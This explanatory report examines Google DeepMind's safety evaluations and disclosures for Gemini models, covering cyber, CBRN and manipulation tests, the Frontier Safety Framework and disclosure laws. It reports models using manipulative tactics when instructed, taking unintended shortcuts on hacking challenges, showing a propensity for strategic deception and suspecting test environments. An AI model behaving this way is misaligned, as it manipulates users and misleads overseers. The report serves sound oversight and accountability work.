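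Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) introduced the study in the post *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*. They said it would help defenders decide which protections to build first, before attackers could exploit AI. The same analysis could show an attacker which stages of an attack are most worth automating. But publication probably helped defenders more, because skilled attackers already know which parts of their work are slow and expensive, while a defender with a limited budget has to choose among many possible threats.

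### Open materials for manipulation studies

The company was more open with its tests of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either talked to the model or read cards that argued for one side, and gave their opinion again. The researchers also invited them to act on their opinion, for example by giving up part of their payment.

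The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In some they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in others they told it not to deceive. In the policy studies, the model used a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its responses when told to and 8.8% when not told to. Yet the extra manipulation often made no significant difference to what people believed or did. The model was most effective on investments, where the odds that people would strengthen an existing preference were 4.8 times as high with a manipulative model as with the cards. On supplements, the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards.

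King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, said that Google DeepMind was releasing "all materials necessary" to run such studies, in order to help protect people and advance the field. The paper includes the policy arguments, the invented investments and supplements, the survey questions and the definitions of eight manipulative tactics. Akbulut and colleagues said they also aimed to release their data. These materials are less hazardous than a collection of attack problems because they mostly help someone measure manipulation. They could still help a propagandist compare messages, but political campaigns and advertisers already know how to run such comparisons.

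For ethical reasons, the team could not cause participants real harm, and it used simulated conversations to try instructions too adversarial for studies with people. King added that the company runs separate tests of its safeguards and of manipulation on subjects such as terrorism. The published results therefore do not cover some of the most dangerous uses.

| Release | Results | Methods | Datasets | Elicitation details | Held back, and reason given |
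|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemini* | In words | Brief outline | Described only | Very few | Scores and detail, left for a later paper |
| 2024 test suite, with *Gemma 2* | Scores, except for CBRN | Detailed | In-house hacking set public, most CBRN questions internal | Size of the gain, in Phuong's talk | CBRN scores and questions, and the techniques behind the gain; no reason |
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Scores by difficulty and skill | Detailed | Private | Agent software in outline | Challenges, to keep them out of training data; full agent software, no reason |
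| Akbulut and colleagues | Detailed | Detailed | Study materials public | Both kinds of instruction described | Data not yet released in March 2026, though planned |

The only clear reason the researchers held material back from these releases was to keep the tests valid. They may also have held some back because it was dangerous, but they did not say so.

### Unpublished safeguards

By July 2026, work on severe risks had spread from one team to many across Google. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) credited the cyberattack and manipulation papers to partner teams and listed another published set of tests, for stealth and situational awareness. Shah and Farquhar also said that their own team contributes to measures that prevent misuse of a model, known as mitigations, and that most of this work "is not published". One exception was a paper on probes, which monitor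 a model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

Shah and Farquhar gave no reason. Secrecy could be sensible, because someone who knows exactly how a safeguard works can look for a way round it. Much of the work may also be engineering too routine to write up. The gap matters more as models improve. In 2024, Google DeepMind could argue that a model was safe because it failed the tests, and outsiders could examine many of the scores. Once a model passes, the company's argument depends on its safeguards, and it has published much less about those.

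## What does Google report about each Gemini model, and what has it promised to disclose?

Outsiders depend on what Google publishes about each Gemini model to judge whether it is dangerous, since even an informative paper on testing methods may not show this. Google usually publishes a model card, a short document on the model's properties, tests and limits, and sometimes also a longer safety report. The rules for the tests are in the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), which Google first issued in May 2024 and has revised three times.

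### What the framework promises

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) is based on Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the ability levels at which a model without safeguards could cause severe harm. For instance, a model reaches the cyber CCL if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, because a later version of the model might reach the CCL before the next full round of tests. In April 2026, Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe. It has set one for CBRN threats and one for stealth and situational awareness, but none for cyberattacks.

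When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the critical capability level (CCL) and draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but if Google thinks the model is still far from the CCL, it may move the threshold instead. Once a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google can release it only after an internal body accepts a "safety case", a reasoned argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable.

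Under Section 5.2, if Google concludes that a model at a CCL poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to the public, it "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities where this would help make frontier AI safer. The information may include the model characteristics relevant to the risk, the design and results of the evaluations, and Google's plans for reducing the risk. All of this is subject to confidentiality, security and commercial considerations. Google may also consider telling other outside organisations, but it doesn't promise a public report.

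The word "unmitigated" greatly narrows this promise. Under the framework, Google releases a model that has reached a CCL only when it judges that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and by then the risk is no longer unmitigated. So the clause would mainly apply to a model that Google has built but not yet made safe, or to one whose safeguards have failed since release. A government would most want to know about these cases. But Google has not promised to tell anyone about a model that reaches a CCL and gets safeguards it considers adequate, or about one that crosses only an alert threshold or a TCL. The 2023 proposal for developers to notify one another at agreed thresholds had no such exception.

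The promise has changed little since it first appeared. In version 1.0, Google said only that it was exploring policies for alerting outside bodies when a model met a test threshold. In February 2025, it made the promise in version 2.0, in nearly its current wording. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) said that version 3.0 sharpened the definitions of the CCLs and added detail on how the company assesses risk. Google's list of changes for version 3.1 includes TCLs, stronger security and a description of internal governance, but nothing on disclosure.

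### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) called this an apparent violation of the company's promises to the US government and international bodies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had committed to publicly disclosing its models' capabilities and limitations and to being transparent about its risk assessments. Seven months before the release, the company's safety team had written that it was proud to lead on transparency. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming".

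The model card came on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found it meager and worrisome. Google responded that it would publish a fuller report "once per model family". The expert feared that this might leave out versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the model they are based on.

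In the opening paragraph of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google also promised separate reports on dangerous-capability evaluations "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". When it updated the card on 9 May, it removed that sentence from the paragraph and added one saying that cards may be updated from time to time. Google continued to publish such results, but readers could no longer hold it to that promise.

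The technical report on the Gemini 2.5 family followed in June. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached no Critical Capability Level, but its hacking results had crossed the alert threshold, and Google had started a response plan. These results made the delay more serious. For about three weeks, people used the model with no safety document to consult.

At first, Google also could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons longer about each question, had reached the CCL for CBRN threats. After further analysis, it concluded that the model had not reached it.

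### What readers can check about Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) was timelier and more detailed. It is 25 pages long and came out in November 2025, the same month as the model. Gemini 3 Pro reached no Critical Capability Level (CCL), but it exceeded the alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Google tested the models' hacking ability with the 50 private challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues had described, concentrating on the 12 hardest. Each of these tests one step of an attack, such as writing code to exploit a known flaw. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one of the 12, the Gemini 2.5 models solved six and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut on two of its 11, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. Google then tried 13 new challenges that simulate a complete attack.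 Gemini 3 Pro could not finish any of them, so Google placed it below the CCL.

This reasoning is clear but open to dispute. The CCL concerns how much help a model gives an attacker, and the 13 new challenges show only that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a whole attack alone. A skilled criminal could do the missing steps and leave the rest to the model. Google's own threat analysis is about how far AI could cut the cost of an attack, yet the report does not estimate how much Gemini 3 Pro would cut it.

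Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 3% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting credit, since 1 − 0.97⁷⁵ ≈ 0.90. This scoring rule is sensible for a warning system, because an attacker can also keep trying, but it means that a score of 11 out of 12 is only weak evidence of reliability. Comparisons with older models are also rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100 attempts, but Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps in each and had extra tools, including web search. Google acknowledged that the comparison was not like for like and said it would rather measure the newest model accurately than keep the test identical.

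Google DeepMind's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro does not contain the "full results" of its evaluations, although the company says on its frontier safety page that its safety reports do.

| Subject | Results published | Methods published | Not published in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN threats | Scores on three outside multiple-choice tests, the rest in words | Types of test, in outline | Open-ended questions, expert scenarios, figures from a laboratory trial |
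| Cyberattacks | Challenges solved, by difficulty | Skills tested, tools, number of attempts | The challenges, and most details of the 13 new ones |
| Manipulation | Effects on beliefs and behaviour, from a study of 610 people | Study design | The score that would trigger an alert |
| AI research | Scores on five tasks from an outside benchmark | Time limits, number of runs, scoring | The score that would trigger an alert |
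| Misalignment | 3 of 11 situational-awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | Described in an earlier paper | Names of the outside testers |

Google's findings on CBRN threats are the hardest for readers to check. Google's experts found the model's answers to open-ended questions generally accurate, but not new or detailed enough for people with low or medium resources to act on. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable, though they added little to what was already on the web. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories that tested whether AI models helped novices with biological work in a real laboratory. Google gave no figures from the trial, which had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

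As with the CBRN scores missing in 2024, it's hard to see how publishing the share of answers that experts judged useful would be dangerous, and without such figures outsiders can't tell whether the margin was wide or narrow. The trial is slightly different because it was still unfinished and Google wasn't running it.

A change in Google's framework makes the CBRN result even harder to interpret. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold. Google then revised the framework to give more weight to expected real-world harm and less to ability alone. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the threshold, although it did notably better than Deep Think on a test of planning DNA cloning and about as well on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. The revision may well be an improvement, because someone who can look up the right answer may still fail to carry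 out the laboratory work. But Google did not report how Deep Think would have done under the new rules, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from the revision. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, Samadi proposes a useful standard for such documents, which is that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim of safety, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. If steps are missing, the reader gets only a summary of the company's judgement and "partial traceability". By this standard, the hacking chapter does fairly well and the CBRN chapter does poorly. Google partly answers this criticism in its framework, where it says that assessments will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing. That is a fair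 reason for not having a formula, but experts can still explain their subjective judgements.

Google described its outside testers only as independent specialist groups. A comment on the newsletter thezvi objected that named testers could have confirmed the basic facts on the day of release. Google did publish some of the testers' less flattering findings, including that the model had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". It judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth or at understanding its own situation. It also published passages from the model's reasoning in which the model seemed to suspect that its surroundings were artificial. Google said it had found no case of the model deliberately doing badly on a test.

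Google published a model card for the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' published documents, the card again placed the model above the cyber alert threshold and below the CCL.

### Gemini 4

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that vetted cyber defenders got access first, without the usual guardrails. The model card is dated 13 October, the same day Google published Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google can therefore give limited access to a model before reporting on it publicly. The framework even lets Google postpone the full assessment for small private releases if an internal body accepts the remaining risk.

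Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than three times as long as the one on Gemini 3 Pro, and much of the extra length covers topics that the earlier report treated briefly. In 2025, Google described its safeguards in general terms and gave no scores for them. The Argon report has about eight pages on testing the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse, including how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. This begins to fill the gap left by the safety team's unpublished work on safeguards.

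In another long chapter, on loss of control, Google reports that AI is not significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, although some parts are being automated with people still involved. Google also states the key assumptions behind its assessment, the kind of step between result and conclusion that Samadi asks for.

Google spends about 11 pages on whether Argon reached the CCL for manipulation, five on the CCL for CBRN and two on the CCL for cyberattacks. Page counts are a crude measure of openness because charts take up room, but manipulation is also the subject on which Google had already released its study materials.

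Gemini 4 Carbon followed a month later. According to *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (Franzen, 2026), Google announced the model on 28 October, gave it to selected defenders first and released it generally on 10 November. On 23 November, Google DeepMind's index of model cards, *Model cards*, had no entry for Carbon, though it had one for Argon and one, dated 5 November, for a smaller release, Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash.

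Google may regard the Argon report as covering the whole Gemini 4 family, in line with its 2025 statement. But it calls Carbon its strongest model, and reassuring results from a weaker model are poor evidence about a stronger one. The framework requires a new assessment when a version's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for safety, but it doesn't require Google to publish it. US officials may have seen more than the public, since TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, an entry in a software directory, says that Google was taking part in the government's voluntary process for testing models before release.

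### Cyber ability as a warning and a selling point

Google also uses hacking ability to sell its models. Kavukcuoglu (2026) advertised "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" in the launch post, *Gemini 4 Carbon*. TrustList lists Google's published scores for the model on three security benchmarks, all measured without guardrails: SEC-bench Pro (88.2%), CWE-bench (71.0%) and ExploitGym (54.8%). Cyber ability is dual use, so defenders who want to find and fix flaws have good reason to look for a high score, even though a high score on similar tasks in a safety report would be a reason for alarm.

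These advertisements weaken one argument for secrecy. Shevlane and colleagues worried that detailed capability scores would push rivals to rush, but Google now gives such scores to a tenth of a percentage point to win customers. So it can't easily argue that publishing its safety-test scores would add much competitive pressure. Google can still argue for withholding the challenges and its best elicitation techniques.

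The two uses also create opposite incentives, because a company gains from a high score in a launch post but may avoid having to add safeguards if the score in a safety test is low. Outsiders can therefore use one to check the other. If a model did very well on advertised hacking benchmarks and badly on the company's private ones, they would have reason to ask how hard the safety testers had tried. The advertised scores can't replace a safety report, however, because Google doesn't say how they relate to the CCL.

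### What the law requires

California law now requires some of Google's disclosures. SB 53, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework. By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may include this information in a model card.

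Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Since the law asks for summaries, a developer can comply without publishing the detailed scores and methods that a scientist would need. Carbon's absence from Google's index does not prove a breach, because the company could have published the required information elsewhere on its website.

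Google has signed the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce those risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials should therefore receive Google's evidence on such a model even if it has reached no CCL, which is considerably more than Google promises any government in section 5.2.
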